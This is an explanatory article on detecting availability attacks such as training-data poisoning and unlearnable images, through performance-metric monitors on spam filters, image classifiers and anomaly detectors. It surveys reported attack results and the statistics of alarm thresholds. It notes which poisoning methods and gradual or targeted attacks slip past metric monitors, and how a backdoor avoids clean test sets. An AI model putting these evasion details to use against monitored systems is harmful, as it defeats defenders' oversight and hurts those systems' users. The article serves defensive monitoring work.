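# Detecting availability attacks on machine-learning systems by monitoring performance metrics

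## What is an availability attack, and why should it show up in performance metrics?

An availability attack tries to make a machine-learning system useless to the people who depend on it. The attacker may corrupt the training data until the system's answers are wrong too often to rely on, or overload the system with work until its answers come too late or cost too much. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the corruption of training data back to 2006, when the target was a program that wrote detection rules for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Because the damage is widespread failure, an obvious defence is to keep measuring how well the system does its job and treat a marked fall as a warning.

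### A filter that keeps learning

A spam filter illustrates how such an attack enters a system. Its designers start with a collection of emails labeled "spam" or "legitimate". During training, a program adjusts the filter's internal numbers so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The operator then deploys the filter to sort new, unlabeled mail.

A spam filter that is trained only once becomes less accurate as spam changes. In *The War Against Spam*, an early account of Gmail's defences, Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen observe that the content and source of a determined campaign can change hourly. The operator therefore retrains the filter in a repeating cycle. The filter sorts incoming mail, users correct some of its mistakes, the corrected messages join the training data, and a new version of the filter replaces the old one. In Gmail, users make these corrections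 by clicking "Report Spam" or "Not Spam".

Anyone can send email, so anyone can add messages to the filter's training data. An attacker with many accounts can also choose some of the labels by marking messages as spam or legitimate. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate. An attacker with deeper access might directly alter the model's parameters or the source code of a library that the training program uses.

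*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) includes a diagram of the loop in which the attacker can contaminate both the data the model learns from and the data the defender later uses to check its predictions against the right answers. Contamination of the evaluation data matters a good deal for monitoring, because an attacker who reaches that data can distort the measurement as well as the model.

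### Availability, integrity and the Berkeley taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues define an availability attack as deliberate interference that disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a system's services. An integrity attack makes the system produce particular outputs the attacker wants while it otherwise keeps working. Spammers mount an integrity attack when they try to get one advertisement into inboxes, or when they try to shift the line between good and bad mail in their favour, as they did with Gmail. Trying to make the filter block so much ordinary mail that its owner switches it off is an availability attack. Spammers may want this because users without a filter see all the advertisements, and a merchant may want ordinary mail blocked so that a competitor loses orders.

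Both motives appear in Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, the fullest statement of a classification that a group at Berkeley had begun to develop four years earlier. It sorts attacks along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes what the model learns, through control over some of the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished model.
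- **Violation.** The attack damages either integrity or availability. Huang and colleagues later added privacy.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a few. An indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of them. Most real cases lie somewhere between these ends.

With the original two kinds of violation, the axes give eight classes of attack, four of which concern availability. An indiscriminate causative attack mistrains the filter so that it blocks normal mail generally. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless this way while controlling 1% of its training messages. A targeted causative attack mistrains the filter to block one expected message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. The exploratory versions flood one inbox, or a whole organisation's inboxes, with stray replies. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues knew of few exploratory availability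 attacks on the learning component itself, and suspected that an attacker who could not influence training had easier ways to stop a service.

The Berkeley group's definition of availability changed between 2006 and 2010. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) required so many errors of both kinds, bad inputs accepted and good inputs rejected, that the system became effectively unusable. The 2010 version ties availability mainly to good inputs rejected. An attack that meets the older definition should lower almost any measure of correctness, but under the newer one an attack can succeed while some measures improve, as a worked example below will show.

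*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between availability during training and availability during inference, when the trained model is run on new inputs. Training-stage availability means that training can produce a valid and usable model, which poisoned data can prevent. Inference-stage availability means that the finished model serves its users on demand and promptly. Floods of dummy requests threaten this, as do inputs that take unusual amounts of time or energy to process. The distinction determines what a defender should measure. Performance metrics summarise how well a model does its task, while resource metrics, such as response time, summarise what it takes to run the model. An attack that slows the model or increases its resource use may leave every performance metric unchanged.

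### Five numbers from one table

Suppose a filter has sorted 1,000 messages, and someone has since established what each one really was. These figures are invented for illustration.

| | Filter blocked it | Filter delivered it |
|---|---|---|
| Really spam (400) | 340 | 60 |
| Really legitimate (600) | 10 | 590 |

The ten blocked legitimate messages are false positives, and the 60 delivered spam messages are false negatives. Four of the standard performance metrics can then be calculated.

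*Accuracy*, the share of all answers that were right, is (340 + 590) / 1,000, or 93%. *Precision*, the share of blocked messages that were spam, is 340 / 350, or 97.1%. *Recall*, the share of spam that the filter caught, is 340 / 400, or 85%. *F1* combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high. It is twice their product divided by their sum, which comes to 90.7%.

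The fifth metric, the *area under the curve*, can't be calculated from the table alone. Most filters give each message a score and block those above some cut-off, so moving the cut-off changes all four cells. The curve plots the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail blocked at every possible cut-off. The table gives one point on this curve, 85% against 1.7%. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. It is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for guessing.

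An attacker could poison the training data so that ordinary words count as signs of spam. The retrained filter catches 396 of the 400 spam messages, but it also blocks 240 of the 600 legitimate ones, which makes it unusable. Accuracy drops to 75.6%, precision to 62.3% and F1 to 76.4%. But recall rises from 85% to 99%, so an operator who watched only recall would think the update had gone well. The area under the curve can also miss an attack. If an attack raised every message's score by the same amount, the order of the scores would not change and neither would the area, although far more legitimate mail would now be above the cut-off. The standard metrics are therefore not interchangeable as alarms, and a defender does better to keep all four cells of the table than any single metric calculated from them.

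The spam filter SpamBayes can label a message "unsure" as well as spam or legitimate. An attack looks more damaging if "unsure" labels on legitimate messages count as errors, so the operator has to decide whether to count them before measuring the error rate.

### What a monitor consists of

A performance monitor has four parts: a measurement, a reference value, a threshold, and a response. The measurement might be the accuracy on the latest 1,000 messages whose correct labels are known. The monitor compares each measurement with the reference value, which might be 93% for the filter above. The threshold sets how far below the reference a measurement may fall before the monitor raises an alarm. The response might be to hold back the new version, restore an older one, halt processing, or call an engineer. Somebody has to choose it in advance, and Bursztein stresses this preparation, including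 knowing whom to call.

Operators run performance monitors whether or not they expect an attack. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry studies and found that the most common goal was to detect a decline in model performance. The suspected causes were usually ordinary ones, such as concept drift, a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct answers that can occur with or without an attacker. Taylor and colleagues describe what amounts to an example. Once filters began to favour authenticated mail from reputable domains, spammers moved to reputable free email services, and a good sending address became weaker evidence of a good message. A defender who wants to monitor performance for attacks therefore often has most of the machinery already, but it will also respond to many changes that are not attacks.

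Two measures of how well a monitor works are its false alarm rate and its detection delay. A false alarm is an alarm raised when performance has not fallen by more than the tolerated amount. Measurements on finite samples vary by chance, so a threshold very close to the reference value produces many false alarms. Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of the harm and the alarm. Setting the threshold further from the reference value reduces false alarms but, for the same attack, tends to lengthen the delay.

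The choice of examples to measure performance on matters as much as the threshold. Live traffic shows what users are experiencing, but its labels may be late, and an attacker may have supplied some of them. The defender can instead use a trusted test set, made up of labelled examples that the defender controls and an attacker cannot alter. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues suggested that the defender of an intrusion detector, a program that watches a network for break-ins, keep a set of known intrusions and their variants. If the detector misclassified a disproportionate number of them after training, that could indicate an attack. They presented this as speculation and left its effectiveness to later research.

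### The NIST claim

In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that availability poisoning attacks are "usually detectable by monitoring the standard performance metrics of ML models" because they "cause a large degradation in the classifier metrics". They listed the same five metrics defined above as examples, but cited no study to support the claim. NIST (2023) had included the same sentence, almost word for word, in a public draft.

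The claim is about poisoning and appears in the taxonomy's section on predictive models, which classify inputs or estimate quantities. It does not extend to attacks on speed and energy use, which the taxonomy also places under availability.

NIST also cautions that detection at the testing or deployment stage "may be less desirable" (the 2023 draft had "is less desirable"), and that many existing defences try instead to prevent the damage during training. If a poisoned mail filter fails its tests, no user has been harmed, but the operator must find the bad data and train again. If the failure only shows up in deployment, people will have lost mail before monitoring detects it.

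Taken as an argument, the claim rests on four premises:

1. The harm is large.
2. It falls on the cases that the defender measures.
3. Correct labels for those cases are available in time.
4. The defender compares the result with a reference that the attack has not touched.

If all four conditions hold, a competent monitor will raise an alarm. So "usually detectable" means that all four usually hold together, though any of them can fail.

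The premise that NIST states outright is that the attack has a large effect, and its definition of the attack partly guarantees this. Vassilev and colleagues describe availability poisoning as typically degrading the model indiscriminately, on all samples. An attack that fits this description will almost certainly change the metrics. But the attacker wants to make the system unusable, which can happen well before its metrics collapse. Barreno and colleagues consider a spam filter unusable if it blocks 10% of legitimate mail. In the table above, that would mean 60 blocked legitimate messages instead of 10, and accuracy would fall from 93% to 88% if nothing else changed. An operator used to concept drift might well respond to that drop by waiting.

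The harm may also be lost in an average or fall outside the measured cases. A targeted availability attack, such as the one that suppresses a single bid, seriously harms one user but is too small to notice in an average over a thousand messages. Averages can also hide an attack on one slice of the traffic, such as one language, region or group of customers. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, so it won't change any test score if no test example contains that trigger.

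The practical difficulty is getting correct labels. The wait for a prediction's correct label, called the label delay, is long for some tasks; a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Naveed and colleagues note that correct labels are often unavailable while a system is running, so operators rely instead on indirect signs, such as a shift in the inputs. Feedback is incomplete even for spam filters, which have millions of users who could report mistakes. Taylor and colleagues report that many users seldom or never give feedback, and that a large number hardly ever look in the spam folder, which is where a successful availability attack puts its victims' mail. Users are therefore least likely to report the errors that matter most here, and some of the reports that do arrive may come from the attacker.

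When a system is retrained, Bursztein recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one before release, which makes sense when the previous one was sound. If earlier poisoned data has already lowered its performance, the baseline is too low, and each further drop can look small. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues warned of this danger for models that learn continuously, writing that gradual attacks on training "may be difficult to detect".

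## How much do known poisoning attacks lower a model's scores?

Researchers have measured drops from a fraction of a percentage point to almost 90 points in the metrics of poisoned models, although according to NIST an availability poisoning attack should cause a large drop. The size of the drop depends less than one might expect on the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Some models were ruined when that share was 1%, and others were barely hurt when it was 80%. The drop also depends heavily on the type of model and on which metric the defender uses.

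### One per cent of a spam filter's mail

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter misclassify 36% of the legitimate messages in a test by adding 101 attack messages to its training set of 10,000, an increase of about 1%. The original training messages came from a public research collection, and half were spam. The attack messages were correctly labeled as spam but contained a huge range of words from ordinary correspondence. SpamBayes scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, so the retrained filter gave everyday words high spam scores. The results varied little across ten runs, each of which held back a different part of the mail for testing.

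The figure of 1% understates the attacker's contribution because the attack messages were very long. The team counted about 6.4 times as many words in 204 of them as in the entire original training set. An operator who checked message lengths might have noticed the attack before measuring any performance metric.

Nelson and colleagues describe the effect on spam as marginal, so the attack's effect on the standard metrics is easy to work out. Suppose the filter made no mistakes before the attack and now blocks every legitimate message it misclassifies. It sorts 10,000 new messages, half of them spam.

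| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked (of 5,000) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Legitimate mail blocked (of 5,000) | 0 | 1,800 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 82% |
| Precision | 100% | 73.5% |
| F1 | 100% | 84.7% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy falls 18 points and precision more than 26, while recall once again gives no warning.

The fall in accuracy also depends on the mix of mail. It equals the share of messages that are legitimate multiplied by the share of those that the filter newly blocks, which here is 0.5 × 0.36, or 18 points. If nine messages in ten were spam, the same damage would lower accuracy by only 0.1 × 0.36, or 3.6 points, and precision would still be 96.2%, although the filter would be just as useless to its owner. The share of legitimate mail blocked is 36% in both cases, so it is a better number to watch for this attack than any of the four in the table.

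The effect on the area under the curve is harder to predict. Nelson and colleagues observed that the attack tends to raise the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, which would preserve some of the ranking. When they let the filter adjust its cut-offs to compensate, it stopped marking legitimate mail as spam. But it then labelled almost all spam "unsure", even with only 1% attack messages, which suggests that the attack also made the ranking worse.

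### Random errors and calculated ones

The crudest kind of poisoning gives some training examples the wrong label at random. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) did this to 5%, 10% and 20% of the training examples from two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). They trained three simple kinds of classifier on 8,000 images from each collection and tested them on 2,000 images with correct labels.

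Logistic regression, which classifies an image using a weighted sum of its pixels, lost 2.4 points of accuracy on MNIST at 5% poisoning and 7.05 points at 20%. A linear support vector machine, which also uses a weighted sum, lost up to 6.6 points on Fashion-MNIST. The random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points. On Fashion-MNIST, its loss shrank from 0.7 points at 5% poisoning to 0.2 points at 20%. A loss of 0.2 points is four of the 2,000 test images, which could easily be chance.

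Random label errors do little harm because they are spread over many wrong classes. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the nine other classes, only about 2% of the pictures of a seven are labelled as a four, while 80% still have the correct label. The errors also affect all classes alike, so accuracy and F1 fall together. F1 averaged over the ten classes stayed within about 0.2 points of accuracy in every condition. An operator could use either metric to monitor for this attack, but with a random forest neither would reveal much.

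Khan and Abusager also planted backdoors in the same models. These are integrity attacks, and they barely changed the usual metrics. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 points, and usually by less than one, although the trigger worked on 96.7% to 100% of the images that carried it.

A more capable attacker calculates which examples would do the most harm. Early attacks of this kind did little damage to neural networks. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls one such attack ineffective because it lowered accuracy by less than 1%. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) reports far larger losses. Its main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network. Adding poison equal to 3% of the clean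 data lowered accuracy by 13.7 points from 94.95%. Two older attacks lowered it by 5.5 and 6.0 points at the same rate.

In that test, most of the damage came from the first few per cent of poison. Poison equal to 10% of the clean data lowered the score by 16.4 points, and as much poison as clean data lowered it by only 18.3. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed therefore gains little by adding more. The pattern does not hold for every model. Logistic regression on MNIST lost 23 points at 3% poison and 64 points at 10%.

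These results depend heavily on what the training program accepts as an image. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) tests the same attack when every poisoned example must be a valid picture with colour values in the normal range. The score on CIFAR-10 then fell by less than one point. A simple check on incoming files can therefore reduce a conspicuous drop to a negligible one.

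The 2025 work also introduced a stronger attack that satisfies the restriction. It corrupted 1,000 of 40,000 training examples (2.5%) and reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. The poisoned network therefore scored lower than a shallower, single-layer network trained on clean data, which reached 83%. The attack calculates how a change to each example would affect the outcome of the whole training run, which presumably requires detailed knowledge of that run. Accuracy still fell by 10.2 points when the training procedure lacked the smoothness that the calculation relies on. A monitor could easily detect a drop of either size on a test set of 10,000 images.

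### Detectors that learn what is normal

Some of the models most vulnerable to poisoning are security tools such as anomaly detectors, which learn from records of normal operation and flag whatever looks different. If the training data includes records of an attack, a detector learns to treat that kind of attack as normal.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested eleven anomaly detectors on about 450,000 readings from an experimental water-treatment plant, 12.14% of which were taken during attacks. They added attack readings to the normal training data, in amounts equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of its size. They then set each detector's alarm level using clean, labelled data and measured its performance on other clean data. A real operator could rarely measure performance under such good conditions.

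Adding a random 1% was enough to ruin several of the best detectors:

| Detector | F1, clean training data | F1, 1% attack readings added | Largest drop in any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based outlier detection | 0.874 | 0.305 | 0.674 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.335 | 0.648 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.398 | 0.660 |
| Neural network reading sequences | 0.881 | 0.440 | 0.442 |

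Other detectors hardly changed. Principal component analysis, which summarises the normal data in a few broad patterns, lost at most 0.045 in F1, and the isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a reading from the rest, lost nothing. But even before any contamination, the isolation forest had an F1 of only 0.733 and missed 42% of attacks. Adding random noise to normal readings, instead of inserting attack readings, made little difference to any of the eleven detectors.

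The first three detectors in the table compare each new reading with the training readings closest to it. A handful of attack readings in the training data can make similar attacks look normal to these detectors, but would barely change a summary of the whole data set. The experiment may exaggerate this weakness because Ozbek and colleagues divided the readings at random. If two readings were taken moments apart in the same attack, one could end up in the contaminated training data and the other in the test data.

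Unlike the poisoned SpamBayes filter, which blocked good mail, a poisoned detector lets attacks through, so its recall falls. Three of the detectors missed more than about 70% of attacks in their worst conditions. Accuracy would hide much of this decline. If the share of missed attacks rose from 20% to 70% and nothing else changed, recall would drop by 50 points, but accuracy would drop by only about six points (0.5 × 12.14%), because only 12.14% of readings are attacks.

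### Images altered by their owners

In much of the research on availability attacks, the "attacker" owns the data. People who don't want others to train models on their photographs can alter each one slightly before publishing it. Researchers call the altered pictures unlearnable examples. They usually let each colour value change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, a difference people generally can't see.

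These attacks lower accuracy severely when they alter every training image. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 18.9%, when guessing would give 10%. But accuracy was 75.6% with 95% of the images altered, 82.2% with 90% altered, and 87.6% with 80% altered.

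*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) explains why leaving some training images unaltered protects the model's accuracy. The attack adds a faint pattern to each altered image that corresponds to the image's label. A network can learn to match these patterns to labels without learning what a bird or a truck looks like, and it then fails on ordinary photographs, which lack the pattern. The clean training images lack it too, so the network still has to learn from their content.

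A short calculation makes the argument more precise. Let α be the share of altered images, and let L<sub>c</sub> and L<sub>u</sub> be the network's average error on the clean and the altered images. The gradient of an error, written ∇L, is the direction of change in the network's internal numbers that increases the error fastest. Each training step moves a small distance η against the combined gradient, so the error on clean images changes by approximately

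−η ∇L<sub>c</sub> · [α ∇L<sub>u</sub> + (1 − α) ∇L<sub>c</sub>].

Liu and colleagues found that the two gradients are nearly perpendicular during training. Their dot product is therefore about zero, which leaves −η(1 − α)‖∇L<sub>c</sub>‖². This is negative as long as any clean images remain and the network can still learn from them, so the altered images slow that learning but don't reverse it.

The effect on accuracy therefore depends on whether the clean images would be enough by themselves. Liu and colleagues reached 88.56% accuracy with only 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all clean, and adding the other 60% in altered form made almost no difference. In their tests, accuracy fell sharply only when more than 80% of the images were altered, which left few clean ones.

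The argument fails if an attacker finds alterations whose gradients oppose those of the clean data. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Zhe and Sakuma, 2025) presents an attack designed for a mix of clean and altered data. With 80% of the data altered, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 60.2%, while seven earlier attacks left it between 86% and 94%. With 40% altered, the new attack left accuracy at 72.0%, and with 20% altered, at 88.4%. These results required changes of up to 25 steps per colour value. At the usual limit of 8 steps, accuracy stayed above 90% even with 80% of the data altered. In another exception, reported in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a model trained on only the clean half of a data set reached 91.16% accuracy, but adding the altered half lowered this to 69.68%.

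The drop in overall accuracy also depends on how the altered images are distributed across classes. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) describes a test in which only some CIFAR-10 classes, such as birds, were altered. Accuracy on those classes dropped to nearly zero, while the others were largely unaffected. Losing one class in ten lowers overall accuracy by about nine points. Spreading the same number of altered images across all ten classes would barely lower it.

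All of these figures come from clean test images. Liu and colleagues also added patterns from the altered training set to test images at random, and their network predicted the pattern's class 96.36% of the time, regardless of what the image showed. The same kind of network scored 12.77% on clean images. A defender who used part of the altered dataset as a test set could therefore measure high accuracy on a model that misclassifies most clean images.

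### When a steady score means nothing

A metric can also stay level because the model had no useful performance to lose. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned five intrusion detectors that learn continuously from the traffic of internet-connected devices. Flipping 40% of the training labels reduced one detector's accuracy from 89.8% to 19.1% and another's from 93.6% to 28.6%. Two others, both single decision trees, stayed at exactly 94.2%.

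The trees' scores, which look immune to the attack, are what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. If 94.2% of the test traffic belongs to one class, always naming that class gives an accuracy of 94.2%. Weighted by class size, precision is then 0.942 × 0.942, or about 0.888 allowing for rounding, and F1 is 0.914. Nwokoye and colleagues report these values for both trees, with and without the flipped labels. Flipping 40% of the labels leaves the larger class in the majority, at about 59%, so a model that always names the majority class would still give the same answer. When the researchers flipped every label, the trees' accuracy fell to 5.8%, the share of the smaller class.

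Poisoning more of the training data also did not always lower accuracy further. When the researchers added random noise to the inputs instead, one detector's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 60.7% with 40% of the training data affected, but was 94.2% with all of it affected. Another detector's accuracy rose from 94.2% to 98.1% with 40% affected. Before using a score as a reference value, a defender should check that it is higher than a model would get by always giving the same answer, for example by measuring recall separately for each class.

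The table below gives the main results in percentage points, with F1 on a scale of 100. The SpamBayes rows use the worked example above.

| Attack | Share of training data controlled | Metric | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes dictionary attack (Nelson and colleagues) | 1% of messages | Accuracy, half the mail spam | 18 |
| Same | 1% of messages | Recall | 0 |
| Random wrong labels, logistic regression, MNIST (Khan and Abusager) | 20% | Accuracy | 7.05 |
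| Same, random forest | 20% | Accuracy | 0.75 |
| Calculated poison, CIFAR-10 (Lu and colleagues) | 3% of the clean data | Accuracy | 13.7 |
| Calculated poison, valid images only (*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*) | 2.5% | Accuracy | 14.4 |
| Attack readings added, angle-based detector (Ozbek and colleagues) | 1% of the clean data | F1 | 57 |
| Same, isolation forest | 1% to 10% of the clean data | F1 | 0 |
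| Altered images, CIFAR-10 (Wang and colleagues) | 100% | Accuracy | 76.6 |
| Same | 80% | Accuracy | 7.9 |
| Altered images, larger changes (Zhe and Sakuma) | 80% | Accuracy | 33.9 |
| Same | 40% | Accuracy | 22.1 |
| Flipped labels, worst-affected online detector (Nwokoye and colleagues) | 40% | Accuracy | 70.7 |
| Same, single decision trees | 40% | Accuracy | 0 |

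## How does a monitor decide that a drop in performance is real?

A monitor measures only a sample of a model's work, so its readings vary even when the model has not changed. A spam filter with a long-run error rate of 5% averages 50 mistakes per 1,000 messages, but it could easily make 40 or 60 in any given 1,000. The operator therefore needs a rule for how many extra mistakes are too many to attribute to chance.

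The calculations below use the error rate (100% minus accuracy) and assume that the correct label arrives right after each prediction. The same rules work for recall if the operator counts only spam, and for the share of legitimate mail blocked if the operator counts only legitimate mail.

### A single test

The simplest rule is to decide in advance how many labelled cases to examine, count the mistakes, and raise an alarm if the count passes a limit. Suppose the normal error rate p<sub>0</sub> is 5%, and the operator wants to detect a rise to p<sub>1</sub> = 7%. The operator accepts a 5% probability of a false alarm and wants a 90% probability of detecting the rise (90% power).

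If nothing has changed, the measured error rate on N cases varies around p<sub>0</sub> with a standard deviation of √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)/N). A limit 1.645 standard deviations above p<sub>0</sub> keeps false alarms to 5%. If the error rate has risen, the measurement varies around p<sub>1</sub> instead, and the limit has to lie 1.282 of the new standard deviations below p<sub>1</sub> to catch the rise nine times in ten. Both distances must fit into the gap between the two rates. Solving for N gives the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its statistics handbook:

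N ≥ [ (1.645 √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + 1.282 √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))) / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) ]²

For a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%, the numerator is 0.3585 + 0.3271 = 0.6856. Dividing by 0.02 and squaring gives 1,175 cases. The alarm limit is then about 71 mistakes, between the 59 expected at 5% and the 82 expected at 7%.

| Error rate rises from 5% to | Labelled cases needed |
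|---|---|
| 5.5% | 16,941 |
| 6% | 4,395 |
| 7% | 1,175 |
| 10% | 221 |
| 23% | 25 |

NIST also describes a small correction to account for mistakes being counted in whole numbers. It increases the sample size by 50 cases in the 7% row and 200 in the 5.5% row, so round figures of 1,200 and 17,000 are close enough. The formula is only rough for samples as small as the one in the last row.

The last row represents an 18-point fall in accuracy, the size of the drop in the SpamBayes example, and a few dozen labelled messages would expose it. The number of labelled cases needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the change, so smaller changes take much longer to detect. An operator who gets 200 labels a day would need about six days to detect a rise in the error rate to 7%, and nearly three months to detect a half-point rise to 5.5%. NIST's claim that availability poisoning is usually detectable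 is plausible largely because a large drop takes so little evidence to detect.

The formula also assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent of one another. This is often untrue of spam, since a single campaign can send hundreds of near-identical messages that the filter gets all right or all wrong. If messages always arrived in identical groups of five, the operator would need five times as many messages.

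### Why daily tests raise too many alarms

The 5% probability of a false alarm applies to each test. An operator who runs the test on a fresh batch every day has a 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup> = 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month, and can expect about 18 in a year.

Testing a growing total instead of fresh batches slows this accumulation but doesn't stop it. Successive totals tend to agree because they share most of their data, but each new batch could still push the total past the limit by chance. Over an unlimited period, this is certain to happen. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the problem with simulated data whose average never changed. They used a standard bound with a 10% chance of being wrong, and its error rate stayed within 10% when they checked it once. When they rechecked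 it as data arrived, up to 1,000 cases, the share of runs in which it had failed at least once soon exceeded 10%.

One obvious fix is to divide the permitted 5% among the tests. An operator who plans to keep testing indefinitely can give the test on day i a share proportional to 1/i², because the sum of those shares is finite. By day 30 the share is only 0.0034%, which moves the limit from 1.645 to about four standard deviations. If the share were halved every day instead, the limit on day 30 would be about 6.5 standard deviations. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections produce looser bounds than a method designed for continuous checking, because they ignore the overlap between one day's total and the next.

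### A test that stays valid at every check

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed such a method. It monitors the *risk*, meaning the average of some bounded penalty per case. With a penalty of 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the risk is simply the error rate. Let R<sub>S</sub> be the risk under the original conditions (the "source") and R<sub>T</sub> the risk in use (the "target"). The operator chooses a tolerance ε, the largest rise that isn't worth an alarm, and the test decides between two hypotheses:

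- H<sub>0</sub>: R<sub>T</sub> ≤ R<sub>S</sub> + ε
- H<sub>1</sub>: R<sub>T</sub> > R<sub>S</sub> + ε

The operator knows neither risk exactly. Before deployment, the operator measures the model on a set of labelled source cases and calculates an upper bound U on R<sub>S</sub>. After every new labelled case, or every small batch, the monitor calculates a lower bound L<sub>t</sub> on R<sub>T</sub>. It raises an alarm as soon as

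L<sub>t</sub> > U + ε.

The lower bounds form a *confidence sequence*, which means the chance that any of them is ever wrong is at most 2.5%, however often the operator looks. An ordinary 97.5% confidence bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong only at a single sample size chosen in advance. An alarm under H<sub>0</sub> requires a lower bound or the bound U to be wrong, so if U also has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

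This guarantee requires wider margins, which delay alarms. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, quote a formula for measurements with a standard deviation of 1. After 1,000 measurements, the 95% confidence sequence extends 0.130 either side of the average, about twice the 0.062 of an ordinary 95% interval. Uncertainty about the reference delays alarms further. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, measuring the reference on 1,000 source cases added a margin of about 2.5 percentage points to a tolerance of 5, so the monitor could raise an alarm only once it had firm evidence that the error rate exceeded the measured reference by about 7.5 points.

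The experiments mostly tested changes that were harmful from the first case. In the simulations, a change in the mix of two classes made a classifier less accurate, and the monitor received 2,000 cases in batches of 50. It detected more of the harmful changes, and detected them sooner, with bounds that adjusted to the variability of the errors than with a standard bound based on worst-case variability. In another experiment, the monitor tracked a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Moving the digits off-centre consistently triggered the alarm, but blurring them or drawing zigzags over them did not, although moving them is arguably the mildest of the three changes to a human reader. A third test added fog to the CIFAR-10 photographs, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. The method thus separated harmful changes from harmless ones, but none of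 the changes were caused by an attacker.

A drifting stream has no single R<sub>T</sub> to estimate, so Podkopaev and Ramdas test the *running risk*, the average of the true risks at every case since monitoring began. When they raised the share of the harder class by ten percentage points after every 200 cases, the test consistently detected the harm. But the running risk gives early cases as much weight as recent ones, so it rises slowly if performance drops after a long period of good results.

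Suppose a filter's error rate is 5% for the first T cases and 15% after that, and the operator tolerates a rise of two percentage points. The average error rate since the start passes 7% only after T/4 cases at the higher rate. That is 2,500 cases if the change comes after 10,000 cases, and 250,000 if it comes after a million. In general, the wait is at least T × ε / (rise − ε) cases, where ε is the tolerated rise and "rise" is the actual one. Allowing for chance makes the wait longer. Restarting the test every month would shorten it, but each restart would add a new 5% chance of a false alarm. Later extensions of the method, such as *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), also monitor the average since the start.

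Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the risk at each moment against a fixed limit. Their method imitates a gambler who starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the error rate is above the limit. After t cases the gambler's wealth is

M<sub>t</sub> = (1 + λ<sub>1</sub>(z<sub>1</sub> − ε)) × … × (1 + λ<sub>t</sub>(z<sub>t</sub> − ε)),

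where z<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, ε is now the limit itself, and λ<sub>i</sub> is the size of the bet, fixed before the label arrives. If the risk never exceeds the limit, no betting strategy can expect to make money, and the wealth has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The monitor raises its alarm at that level.

With a limit of 7% and λ = 0.6, each mistake multiplies the wealth by 1.558 and each correct answer by 0.958. If the true error rate is 15%, the wealth grows by about 3% per case. It reaches 20, the alarm level for δ = 5%, after about 100 cases.

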